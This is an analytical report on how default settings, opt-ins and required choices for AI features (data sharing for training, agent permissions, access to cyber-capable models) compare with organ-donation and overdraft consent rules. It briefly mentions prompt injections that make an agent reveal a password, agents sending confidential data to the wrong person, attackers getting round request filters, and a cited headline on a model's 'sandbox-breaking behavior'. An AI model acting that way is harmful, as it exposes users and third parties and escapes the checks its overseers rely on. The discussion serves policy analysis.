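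EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, by default. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work can copy it for this purpose unless the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" that use. Owners of online material can do this by suitable methods, such as machine-readable means. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

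EU countries have worded the rule differently in their national laws. According to Lawenda, Germany accepts a reservation of rights for online works only in machine-readable form, Poland also asks for metadata, and Slovakia doesn't specify a form. Courts have disagreed about whether an ordinary sentence on a website is enough. An Amsterdam court found that an instruction file naming only certain AI crawlers did not reserve the owner's rights.

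Nobody yet knows whether a refusal of AI training counts if a platform wrote it and the site's owner never saw it. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies account for 15 to 78 per cent of the refusals in the five countries Lawenda studied. An AI developer could argue that a rightholder can't have "expressly" reserved anything by opening an online shop. The shop's owner could reply that the platform runs the website on their behalf, and that an owner who disagrees with the refusal has to turn it off.

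A German case gives the owner some support. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, an organisation that compiles image collections for AI training, over a picture on an image agency's website. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg treated the agency's reservation as the photographer's own. But the agency had a contractual licence to his work, whereas an e-commerce platform may have no rights in its customers' texts and photos. Many website owners don't own the rights to everything they publish either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the case for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. A separate case before the EU's Court of Justice, also pending in October, concerns whether the mining exception applies to training a language model.

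If courts required proof that an owner personally chose to refuse, they would treat the two defaults unequally. An owner who had never thought about AI training would count as permitting it without any evidence of a decision, while an owner whose platform refused for them would have to show that they meant to refuse. Platforms could avoid this dispute by asking each owner during signup. Lawenda suggests such a prompt as the design that ties a refusal most closely to an informed choice, though fewer sites would probably refuse than if platforms refused automatically.

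### Consent to AI training in the United States

American law leaves suppliers much freer to choose the default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* reports that the United States had no general federal privacy law in 2025, and that proposals had repeatedly died in Congress, most recently in 2024. California has the strongest state law. It gives residents the right to have their data deleted, to opt out of its sale or sharing, and to limit the use of sensitive information, but it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data. A supplier that trains its own model on its users' chats may not be selling or sharing data as the law defines those terms, so the right to opt out offers those users little help.

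Nineteen other states had passed consumer privacy laws by 2025, but none was as broad as California's or written with AI training in mind. Another California law, in effect since 2026, requires developers to publish only high-level summaries of their training data, so a user wouldn't be able to tell whether their own conversations were included.

The Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete personal information they had misused and the algorithms they had built with it. As of 2025, it had not taken such action against any large developer of language models for violating users' privacy.

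Senators have introduced two bills to replace opt-out defaults with an opt-in rule. The AI CONSENT Act, which Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced in March 2024, would have required companies to obtain informed consent before training on consumers' data. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train on their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent.

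An opt-in law of this kind would stop companies from enrolling users who never answered. The overdraft rule had the same aim, but banks still got consent from many customers who misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Willis doubts that tighter rules on persuasion would solve the problem, because companies can adapt their marketing faster than regulators can respond, and the US Constitution protects commercial speech. She argues that when companies oppose a default, the harmful practice also needs direct limits. The CFPB tried this for overdrafts with a separate rule on the fees of very large banks, which was due to start in October 2025. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Regulations Under Review* lists the rule's repeal in May 2025.

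## Why uptake is a poor measure of risk

The harm from a risky AI capability depends on who has it turned on, how they use it and how much damage follows when something goes wrong. Uptake measures only how many people have it on. For a group of similar users, the expected harm in a year is

*H* = *n* × *u* × *r* × *L*

where *n* is the number of users with the setting on, *u* is how often each of them uses it, *r* is the chance of harm each time, and *L* is the average loss, including losses to other people. Total harm is the sum over all groups. Changing a default can cut *n* sharply and still leave most of the harm in place, if the users it affects were never likely to cause much.

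### Misuse by people who want the capability

Suppose 1,000 people have access to an agent that can search computer systems for security flaws. Ten of them intend to break into other people's systems. If the capability is off by default, nine of the ten turn it on and one never finds the setting.

| | Users | On, if on by default | On, if off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend misuse | 10 | 10 | 9 |
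| Want it for ordinary work | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Keep either default | 760 | 760 | 0 |
| Would turn it off | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 189 |

Turning the capability off by default lowers uptake by 80 per cent, from 950 users to 189, but the number of people misusing it falls only from ten to nine. The share of active users who intend harm therefore rises from about 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. A supplier that tracked misuse per active user could wrongly conclude that the cautious default had increased misuse.

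The nine-out-of-ten figure is a guess, but somebody planning a break-in has a strong reason to look for the setting, and the few clicks needed to turn it on are a small part of the work. An attacker doesn't need the persuasion that banks had to use to get frequent overdrafters to opt in. Donor registers have no equivalent group, because nobody registers as a donor to hurt someone.

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with warning labels. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* argues that a nudge can have an average effect in the right direction and still do harm if it influences the wrong people. In one experiment, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks before and after seeing a label. The labels reduced demand for sugary drinks, but mostly among people whose choices were already less distorted by poor nutrition knowledge or weak self-control. Graphic warnings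 reduced demand more than an enlarged nutrition label did, so they would look better if judged by average effect, but the researchers estimated that they left people worse off than the nutrition label would have.

Unlike labels, which work on people who read them, defaults work on people who don't look at their settings. An "off" default is therefore a poor safeguard against deliberate misuse, but it may be a good one against accidents.

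### Accidents among people who never chose

Now suppose that the same capability can cause accidents, for example when a prompt injection makes the agent reveal a password, and that 5 per cent of the people who use it for ordinary purposes have one each year. If it is on by default and everyone who has it uses it, the 940 ordinary users have 47 accidents a year. If it is off by default, only the 180 who wanted it are exposed, and they have nine. Accidents fall by 81 per cent, about as much as uptake does.

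The reduction is much smaller if the people who keep the default rarely use the capability. If only one in ten of the 760 used it, there would be about 13 accidents with the capability on by default and nine with it off. That is a fall of 30 per cent, although uptake would still fall by 80 per cent.

The "off" default for ChatGPT's discoverable chats probably prevented many accidents. A cautious default helps less when people abandon it, as many Claude Code users did with the permission prompts.

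To compare accidents with misuse, we also need to know how serious each is. If one attacker does as much damage as 100 accidents, total harm in the example is 1,047 units with the capability on by default (10 × 100 + 47) and 909 with it off (9 × 100 + 9). That is a fall of 13 per cent, and 100 of the 138 units avoided come from the single attacker who never found the setting. The value of the default then depends mostly on how many attackers it deters, and we can't learn that from studies of pension savers, organ donors or ordinary chatbot users.

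When attackers have little use for a capability, such as letting an agent reorganise the user's own files, most of the harm comes from accidents. Evidence about inattentive consumers is much more useful in these cases.

### Harm to people who never saw the setting

The main effect of organ donation on other people is that several patients may receive a transplant. Relatives can suffer if surgeons take organs against the family's wishes, but hospitals usually ask them first. A default that produces more donors therefore mostly benefits other people, which is the main argument for presumed consent.

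The effects of AI settings on outsiders are more often harmful. An agent with permission to send messages can email confidential information to the wrong person. A user who shares conversations for training may have typed in a friend's medical history or a client's contract. Instagram's image tool let people put others in AI-generated pictures without telling them. In each case, the settings page shows one person's choice but not whether the other person agreed.

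Better-informed users would not solve this, because a user can understand a setting, judge correctly that it benefits them, and turn it on even though most of the risk falls on others. Allcott and colleagues allow for this in their model by counting costs to outsiders separately from consumers' mistakes. In the drinks experiment, for example, they add a cost to the health system for each sugary drink, however carefully the buyer has chosen it.

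Almost all the harm from deliberate misuse falls on outsiders, so an attacker's willingness to turn on a hacking tool is no evidence that society benefits. By contrast, a bank customer who opts in to overdrafts pays the fees herself, so her choice is at least some evidence that she expects to benefit.

Suppliers sometimes use contracts to decide who pays for outsiders' losses. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation that gets access to less restricted models must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses that access in breach of the terms. This gives the organisation a financial reason to supervise its staff, but it gives the people who could be harmed no say in whether to accept the risk.

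### When the product changes after the user agrees

What registered organ donors agree to changes little over decades, although surgeons develop new techniques. AI suppliers can change what a setting allows within weeks by updating the model, the tools it can use or the accounts it can reach. Users' recorded opt-in or opt-out status stays the same, so uptake doesn't show the change.

Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are an example of this. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and organisations have to apply for it.

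In October 2026, Anthropic invited security teams to apply for access that covered Mythos 5.1 and "new models moving forward" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 followed a month later. It could rediscover 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in one test, up from 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and it scored 76.3 per cent on another cybersecurity test, up from 61.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An organisation approved in October had agreed to receive future models, but neither it nor Anthropic's reviewers could have known exactly how capable the next one would be.

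Safeguards can change too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests after Anthropic changed its safeguards in August, though areas such as virology and toxicology were still barred. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

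These falls don't show whether Fable became more dangerous, because a filter blocks less both when it stops fewer harmless requests and when it misses more attacks. Anthropic said the new safeguards were as robust as before. As with uptake, the count alone isn't enough to tell a good change from a bad one. Somebody also has to check how many of the requests that got through were dangerous.

The conditions attached to a product can also change. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default so that it can monitor their use for safety, which matters to companies that had arranged for their supplier to store nothing. Anthropic lets some security customers keep such an arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until it can run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* links the 30-day period to an executive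 order that created a voluntary framework for showing new models to the US government before release. Forrester is concerned that customers now have to consider possible government access as well as safety monitoring. A company that moved to the new models for their abilities might not have noticed that its data arrangements were changing.

OpenAI's biology programme applies a default to later changes in its terms. OpenAI can change the terms by posting an update, and an organisation accepts the new version by continuing to use the programme. But the organisation must tell OpenAI in writing if anything in its application stops being accurate. Requiring fresh agreement to every small change would cause approval fatigue. However, if a customer count includes people who accepted new terms by doing nothing, it is weak evidence that they still agree.

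### When an administrator chooses

An uptake figure from business accounts may reflect very few decisions. Garner Health, for example, chose auto mode for its whole staff. Suppose 50 companies each have 200 employees, and administrators at 30 of them turn a setting on for everyone. Uptake is then 60 per cent of 10,000 people. If each person had decided independently, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point. Because only 50 people decided, it is about 14 points, and the figure still doesn't measure what the other 9,950 wanted.

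Administrators have particular influence over the riskiest capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected organisations access to a version of its Gemini model for cybersecurity. Each organisation may extend access only to its own teams for security, incident response or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), and it must track what those teams do. Applicants to OpenAI's biology programme must have authority to act for the organisation or the proposed users. The application form includes questions about the organisation's controls on insider threats and a requirement that it report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

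Leaving a setting to an administrator takes the choice away from users, but it can prevent misuse that a default wouldn't. An employee who plans to steal data can change a personal setting in seconds. If only an administrator can change it, the employee has to persuade the administrator or break into their account. The protection depends on how carefully the administrator decides. An administrator who turns a capability on for the whole company because a few engineers need it also gives it to the thief and to hundreds of people who have no use for it.

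### Access by application

Suppliers have extended the same principle to users who have no company that the supplier could rely on to supervise them. They block dangerous requests for most users and require anyone who needs more access to apply, rather than offering a toggle. *Asymmetry by Design*, a proposal from June 2025, described such a scheme for cybersecurity. It argued that developers would need filters that classify requests accurately and resist attempts to bypass them. Developers would also need to identify trusted researchers and monitor their use, partly because attackers can steal a trusted person's login.

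When the filters on Anthropic's Fable block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). A user whose harmless question is blocked still gets a reply, though perhaps a weaker one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch in June 2026, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

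Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access. Individuals, such as independent researchers and people who maintain open-source software, can apply for the lowest, Defense Access. Only business customers on an Enterprise plan or using Anthropic's developer platform can apply for the other two, as Anthropic explains on its support site.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and began extending it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes tiers of access based on how much users prove about themselves. The ordinary models refuse fewer requests from people who pass the first identity check. People who show that they defend computer systems can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI reasons that risk depends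 on the user as well as the model, so safeguards should depend on both.

Google checks the background of organisations that apply to Fairwind and forbids them to share or resell access. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners.

Suppose that the 1,000 users in the earlier example have to apply for the capability instead of just switching it on. Half of the 180 who want it for ordinary work apply, and the supplier approves 81 of them. One attacker gets access with a false application, and two more get around the filter. The number of people misusing the capability falls from nine under the "off" default to three, but 99 people who want it for ordinary work no longer have it.

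Uptake would be 82 people, or about 8 per cent. That figure leaves out the two attackers who got round the filter, because they are not on the list of approved users. It also leaves out the value of the work the 99 would have done. Some of them might have been looking for the same flaws as the attackers, but to fix them.

### Who is shut out

The main objection to these schemes is that the supplier decides who may protect themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic was offering its first Mythos model mostly to American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to government agencies. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that this could leave Europe more exposed to AI-powered attacks and more dependent on American technology. Anthropic has since extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and opened its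 application scheme. The objection is now weaker, but European defenders still depended for a time on a foreign company's decision.

Governments can restrict access too. Within a week of Fable 5's release, US government limits led to its sudden shutdown. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the same tools help defenders and attackers, so a restriction aimed at one group affects the other. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Anyone who had built their defences around either model had to manage without it in the meantime.

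How the supplier makes its decisions also matters. OpenAI says it wants to use objective criteria and automated identity checks because it doesn't think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. This is easier in cybersecurity, where it accepts individuals, than in biology, where it accepts only organisations. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI limits access to select institutions with service agreements and acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Google had not published its selection criteria when it announced an earlier cybersecurity model in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

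*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten schemes that give academic and nonprofit researchers access to advanced AI or computing power. Five accepted only certain types of institution. An independent biologist may be as trustworthy as one at a university, but a university gives the supplier an address, a set of rules and somebody to hold responsible. Filtering by institution therefore makes vetting easier but excludes some people who pose no danger.

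Lavinda found only three hidden entry requirements across all ten schemes, though she had expected many. The bigger problem came after approval. For eight or nine of the schemes, depending on how she coded them, the public terms didn't make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by their institution. She also describes being awarded a workspace with 25 seats. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, so she asked for permission to use the workspace with public data. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automated ticket.

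One researcher's experience can't show how common such delays are, and the university may have been considering her request. But the supplier could count the award as access even though her team did not yet have permission to use it.

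## Choosing between on, off and a required answer

A supplier that lets users control a feature must still decide what happens to those who never change the setting. It can leave the feature on, leave it off, or require every user to choose. Governments have the same options for donor registration, and most of the arguments about which to choose come from the debate over presumed consent.

### Following the majority

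A common rule is to set the default to what most people want, so that fewer have to switch. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar trace the rule to the economic analysis of contracts, where a default that suits most people keeps down the total cost of changing it. Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell (2020) give a version of this rule some mathematical support in *Optimal Default Options*. They found that minimising a weighted count of opt-outs comes close to the best policy when the person who sets the default and the people who live with it agree on what the activity is worth. That condition is doubtful for data sharing, which benefits the supplier even when the user gets nothing.

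According to *Presumed dissent* (Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson, 2022), all four UK administrations argued for presumed consent on the grounds that most people want to donate. Before the law changed in England, 65 per cent of people said they were willing to donate, but only 39 per cent had registered. Whether a majority wanted to donate therefore depends on whether we judge preferences by what people say or by what they do, and Williams and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which to use.

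Most people may support something in general but not every part of it. In an American survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 90.4 per cent of people supported organ donation, but only 64 per cent would donate their hands and 46.9 per cent their face. *Take My Kidneys But Not My Corneas* describes a hypothetical country where 85 per cent of people are willing to donate organs but only 35 per cent would donate their corneas. Officials who cited the 85 per cent to justify presumed consent for corneas would mislead the public.

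An opt-in form prompts people to choose which organs to donate, but under an opt-out law, people who do nothing never see those options. Similarly, users may be happy to share some conversations for training but not others, and a single switch that is on by default doesn't prompt them to choose which.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Choosing a default by counting preferences treats every mistake as equally serious. Under presumed consent, surgeons will sometimes remove organs from people who didn't want to donate, while under the American opt-in system they fail to remove organs from people who did. Gill (2004) argues in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* that the first mistake is morally no worse than the second, and that presumed consent would produce fewer mistakes because most people want to donate.

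We can turn this comparison into a rule. Suppose that a share *p* of people want a setting on and the rest want it off, and that a share *s* of those who get the wrong default switch, whichever default it is. If the setting starts on, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) of people keep it on against their wishes, at a cost of *E* each. If it starts off, *p*(1 − *s*) go without something they wanted, at a cost of *M* each. The factor 1 − *s* cancels, so "on" is better only if

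(1 − *p*)*E* < *pM*

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than *E* ÷ (*E* + *M*). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent and the majority decides. If Gill is right that *E* is no greater than *M* for organs, the threshold for presumed consent is 50 per cent or lower.

For an AI capability, *E* may be much larger than *M*. Suppose one in 1,000 people who have network access on against their wishes loses £5,000 when an attacker steals a password, and the others lose nothing. *E* is then £5 on average. If going without network access wastes £1 of a user's time, *E* = 5*M* and the threshold is 83 per cent. With *p* = 0.7, an "on" default costs 0.3 × 5*M* = 1.5*M* and an "off" default costs 0.7*M*, both multiplied by 1 − *s*. "Off" is therefore the better default, even though most people want the setting on.

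The rule also assumes that people switch equally often in both directions, which is unlikely for agent permissions, because users notice prompts more than their absence. Suppose that the two mistakes are equally bad and 70 per cent of users want the agent to act without asking. If prompts are on by default and 60 per cent of these users turn them off, 28 per cent of all users are left with the wrong setting (0.7 × 0.4). If prompts are off by default and only 10 per cent of the users who want them turn them on, 27 per cent of all users are left with the wrong setting (0.3 × 0.9). The two defaults are almost equally good, even though most users don't want prompts, because users turn off unwanted prompts much more often than they turn on missing ones.

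### Gill's critics

In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay objects that Gill answers the wrong question. Gill accepts that doctors need explicit permission to interfere with the body of someone who can still make decisions. He thinks this rule can't apply to brain-dead patients, because doctors have to do something with the body. Gill concludes that they should do what the patient would have wanted. MacKay replies that a donor register deals with living people, whom the government could ask.

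In MacKay's view, respect for autonomy requires asking people when doing so isn't unreasonably burdensome, the decision may really arise, and the choice is likely to matter to them. For example, he says a surgeon who may have to give a blood transfusion while a patient is unconscious should ask beforehand, in case the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, finds MacKay's objection unconvincing but also rejects Gill's main premise, that we ought to adopt whichever policy frustrates the fewest wishes.

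Even if Gill is right about organs, his argument gives little support to presumed consent for AI users. It depends on the patient no longer being able to answer, whereas a supplier could ask a chatbot user on screen. The error rule is still useful for settings too minor to ask about, and for deciding what should happen until a user answers.

### Harm to others and permanent mistakes

So far, the rule counts only costs to the person whose setting it is. Let *X* be the average harm to other people from each extra person who has the setting on because of the default. Starting on rather than off adds a share 1 − *s* of all users, so this factor cancels again and "on" is better only if

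(1 − *p*)*E* + *X* < *pM*

Suppose that 90 per cent of users want the setting on and *E* = 5*M*. Without harm to others, "on" is the better default, because 0.5*M* is less than 0.9*M*. If *X* is also 0.5*M*, the left side becomes 1.0*M* and "off" is better, even though nine users in ten want the setting on. *X* should exclude harm from deliberate attackers who would find the switch anyway, but include harm from users who have no preference, because their agents can still harm other people.

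For organs, *X* is negative, because a donation benefits the patients who receive a transplant. With *p* = 0.7 and *E* = 5*M*, presumed consent is the better default if the benefit to others exceeds 0.8*M*. A government could therefore support presumed consent even if it believed that wrongly taking organs is five times as bad as wrongly leaving them. The choice of default matters less where relatives decide most cases, because it then rarely causes either mistake or leads to an extra transplant.

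The rule also takes for granted that switching undoes the mistake. By the time a user turns off data sharing, the supplier may already have trained a model on their chats. If all the harm comes before anyone switches, everybody who objects bears the cost *E* under an "on" default, including those who later leave. "On" is then better only if

(1 − *p*)*E* < *p*(1 − *s*)*M*

If *p* = 0.9 and *E* = 5*M* again, with no harm to others, and half of the dissatisfied users switch, the loss per person is 0.5*M* with "on" and 0.45*M* with "off", so "off" is now slightly better. An easier switch strengthens the case for "off" here, because it helps people who want to turn the setting on but comes too late for those who wanted it off.

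Organ donation doesn't have this imbalance. People can change their recorded status until they die, but after that surgeons can't undo either mistake. They can't return the organs of someone who objected, or go back for those of a willing donor they passed over.

### Whether silence counts as consent

Some defenders of presumed consent argue that silence can be real consent. MacKay discusses the philosopher Ben Saunders, who compares it to staying silent in a meeting where the chair declares a motion carried if nobody objects. Saunders thinks that people who don't opt out have consented, as long as the government has clearly told them how it will interpret their silence and opting out isn't too burdensome.

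MacKay adds that people must understand what their silence means, and he doubts that many do. In a European survey he cites, only 28 per cent knew their country's rules on donation. The figure was 19 per cent in Austria and 21 per cent in Spain, both of which presume consent. By MacKay's standard, most Austrians who have not objected have not consented. Awareness seems to be about as low among chatbot users, since 29 per cent of those in the British survey knew they could opt out of training.

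MacKay doesn't conclude that presumed consent is always wrong, because saving lives may outweigh the failure to get consent. A supplier would find it harder to defend training on chats this way, unless it could show a comparable public benefit.

Sunstein makes a narrower version of the objection in *Autonomy by Default*. He argues that defaults don't in themselves intrude on autonomy and can even protect it, because making people decide everything would use up attention they need for more important things. Nobody is wronged when an employer sets the office printer to print on both sides, or when a state registers its residents to vote unless they decline. But Sunstein thinks certain losses should require people's explicit agreement. His example is a tax authority that gives 1 per cent of everyone's after-tax income to charity unless they object. If presumed consent to organ donation is wrong,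 he argues, it is wrong for a similar reason.

Sunstein's distinction separates AI settings that look alike on a settings page. An agent that tidies the user's files by default is close to the printer example, while one that spends the user's money is closer to the charity example. Data sharing also resembles the charity example, because the supplier takes something from one person for its own benefit and that of other users. The user keeps the conversation, so they lose privacy and control rather than property. People who think that loss is trivial will see no need for explicit consent, so the argument about defaults becomes one about how much privacy is worth.

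### Making the supplier explain itself

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed that a default should sometimes disadvantage the better-informed party, so that it has to reveal what it knows to change the default. An old rule of English contract law has this effect. A carrier that delivers late owes only for losses it could have foreseen, so a mill owner who would lose a lot of money without a spare part has to say so in advance. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

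An AI supplier knows far more than its users about how it trains on chats and how often attackers hijack its agents. If data sharing is off by default, the supplier has to give users a reason to turn it on, but if it is on by default, fewer users will opt out when the supplier says less about it.

With an opt-in donor register, the health service likewise has to persuade people to sign up, and a good explanation can help. In part of the Massachusetts experiment, Kessler and Roth showed some people a list of the organs they could donate. Among those not yet registered, the list raised registrations by about 12 percentage points, although with 213 people the result is only borderline statistically significant. People who saw the list also tended to give higher estimates of how many lives one donor could save.

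The weakness of the information argument is that a company can persuade people to leave a default without informing them, as the banks did with overdrafts. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call a default "slippery" when people leave it without understanding the choice. In pension plans, about 60 per cent of employees left a default of saving nothing, and a similar share left a default of saving 3 per cent of their pay, many without the information they needed. An "off" default gives a supplier a reason to talk to its users, but other rules have to make sure the information is accurate.

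### What happened when California required an answer

A supplier or government that requires an answer doesn't have to guess what silent people want. In the 2003 donor experiment, people given no default agreed to donate almost as often as those under opt-out. Such findings encouraged several American states to rewrite their forms.

Californians applying for a driving licence used to be able to tick a box to join the organ donor register. From 1 July 2011, the form instead asked them to choose between joining and "I do not wish to register at this time". Staff were supposed to ask anyone who left the question blank. While governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger credited the change to lobbying by Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, who had needed an organ himself.

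In the quarter before California introduced the new question, 27.4 per cent of applicants registered. In *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, Kessler and Roth (2014) compared the three quarters before the change and the three after it with the same period in other states, where registrations were slowly rising. They concluded that the new question had lowered California's rate by 2 to 3 percentage points.

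Their 2025 study used more data and put the fall in California at between 1.9 and 5.4 points. It also examined New York, which made the same switch in 2013, and Hawaii, which went from a yes/no question to a tick box in 2014. New York showed no clear change, and Hawaii's rate fell, if anything, after it dropped the yes/no question. Across the three states, the estimated effect of the yes/no question on registrations was −0.1 points (95 per cent interval roughly −2.5 to +2.3). The fall in California may therefore have had another cause, but a large increase from requiring an answer looks very unlikely.

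The Massachusetts experiment gave a similar but less precise result. Among the 377 people who arrived unregistered, the registration rate was 3.7 percentage points lower for those who had to choose yes or no than for those who could leave a box blank. The interval runs from about −13 to +5 points, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. It excludes anything close to the 37-point gain in the 2003 experiment, in which nobody was actually registering.

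### How relatives interpret a recorded "no"

A yes/no question can also affect whether relatives agree to donation, because it turns some people's silence into a refusal. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online what relatives should do in several imaginary cases. About 94 per cent of respondents favoured donation if the dead person had registered, whichever form that person had seen. Support was 38.1 per cent if the person had not ticked a box, and 26.7 per cent if the person had chosen "no".

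If 60 of 100 potential donors are unregistered and real relatives behave like these participants, 23 of those 60 would become donors after a tick-box question and 16 after a yes/no question. However, these answers are hypothetical, and Kessler and Roth's own results show how badly hypothetical answers can predict real donation decisions.

Losing those seven donors is a drawback if the only aim is more transplants, but it may be an improvement under the error rule, because some of the seven had objected and couldn't say so with the tick box. How many had really objected depends partly on the wording. California's "at this time" sounds like a postponement, and New York's alternative to "yes" was "skip this question", which gives relatives hardly more information than an empty box.

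### A required question at first use

Based on these results, a supplier has no reason to expect that a compulsory question would win many more users than a visible checkbox. Either would probably attract more people than a switch hidden in a menu, since 27 per cent of the unregistered people in Massachusetts joined when asked again.

Whether a required question is better than a default depends on how many people answer it correctly. In the earlier case, 70 per cent of people want the setting on and *E* = 5*M*. If only 10 per cent of people with the wrong default would switch, the average harm per person is 1.35*M* when the setting starts on and 0.63*M* when it starts off. If everyone has to answer and one in ten picks the wrong option, the average harm is 0.1 × (0.3 × 5*M* + 0.7*M*) = 0.22*M*, plus the trouble of answering. If three in ten pick the wrong option, it rises to 0.66*M* plus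 that trouble, and the supplier would do better to leave the setting off without asking.

First use is a bad time to get accurate answers, because people haven't yet seen what the feature does and want to get on with their task. The supplier could wait to ask about network access until the agent first needs it. Data sharing has no such moment, but the supplier could leave it off for the first few weeks and ask once people know what sort of things they tell the chatbot.

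Kessler and Roth suggest testing an "I am not sure" or "Ask me later" option on donor forms and giving more information to people who choose it. The same option could help uncertain AI users, but the supplier would still need a default until they decide.

Requiring users to answer a question about each of a product's 40 settings would use up the attention that Sunstein wants to protect. MacKay's three conditions are a reasonable way to choose which questions to ask. Asking on a screen is easy, so the supplier mainly has to consider whether the situation is likely to arise and whether users would care about the answer.

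### Different defaults for different groups

A single default may suit nobody very well if users differ. Suppose that *E* = 3*M*, so that the threshold is 75 per cent. Half of an agent's users are hobbyists and half are professionals, and 90 per cent of the hobbyists and 50 per cent of the professionals want it to edit files without asking. Only 70 per cent of all users want the setting on, so a common default should be off, with an average loss of 0.7*M* per person before anyone switches. Turning it on for the hobbyists alone reduces the average loss to 0.4*M*.

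Donation law already makes such distinctions. Williams and colleagues write that opt-out systems commonly require explicit consent for children, adults who lack capacity, foreign visitors and new residents. The UK's laws also exclude many organs and tissues used in novel or experimental transplants. The error rule supports a similar distinction when applied to the American survey. Presumed consent for faces fails even if wrongly taking a face is no worse than wrongly leaving it, because fewer than half of people would donate theirs. For hands, which 64 per cent would donate, it fails if wrongly taking them is twice as bad as wrongly leaving them.

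But the UK's list doesn't follow preferences closely. According to *Take My Kidneys But Not My Corneas*, the governments drew it up mainly to keep the law consistent across the country. Among families who agreed to donation in 2019–20, 51 per cent refused to give the corneas and 0.25 per cent refused to give the kidneys.

AI suppliers can tell business accounts from personal ones, or adults from teenagers, using information they already have. Finer groups are harder to justify for data sharing. For example, to turn sharing off for people who have sensitive conversations, a supplier would first have to analyse those conversations.

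### Permissions that expire

Massachusetts removes people from its donor register unless they reconfirm each time they renew their driving licence or identity card. Ohio keeps donors registered without asking them again. The evidence favours Ohio's approach, since only 6 of the 666 registered donors in Kessler and Roth's experiment left the register when given the chance. If 5 per cent of donors overlooked the question at renewal, Massachusetts would lose more than five willing donors for every one who wanted to leave.

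Expiry makes more sense for agentic permissions, because what the user has agreed to can change. Someone who lets an agent run freely for an afternoon on a test project may not want it to do the same next month on a live database. A supplier could end the permission when the session closes, or when the agent gains a new tool or access to another account. Fixed monthly renewals would be easier to build, but they would interrupt users when nothing had changed. People who keep renewing the same permission will probably stop reading the request.

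### Prompts only for consequential actions

A supplier can also let the agent handle routine actions and prompt the user only before those that could do serious damage. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to answer, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and users catch 14 per cent of the harmful ones, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers. Answering 1,000 prompts then takes almost three hours and prevents an average of 0.14 harmful actions. The prompts are worth the time only if a harmful action would lose the user more than about 20 hours of work.

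If the supplier asks only about a class of actions in which one in 50 is harmful, and users catch half of the harmful ones because they see fewer prompts, the break-even point falls to about 17 minutes lost per harmful action. Both improvements are assumptions, and nobody knows how far users' attention would recover from approval fatigue. But even if users still caught only 14 per cent of harmful actions, the break-even point would be about an hour.

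The difficulty is deciding which actions are consequential. Deleting a file may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether a copy exists. A supplier that wants its agent to look fast also has a reason to keep the list of consequential actions short. Most users will never edit that list, so it is a default too. Programmers and people who use an agent for their email need different lists because they can undo different agent actions.
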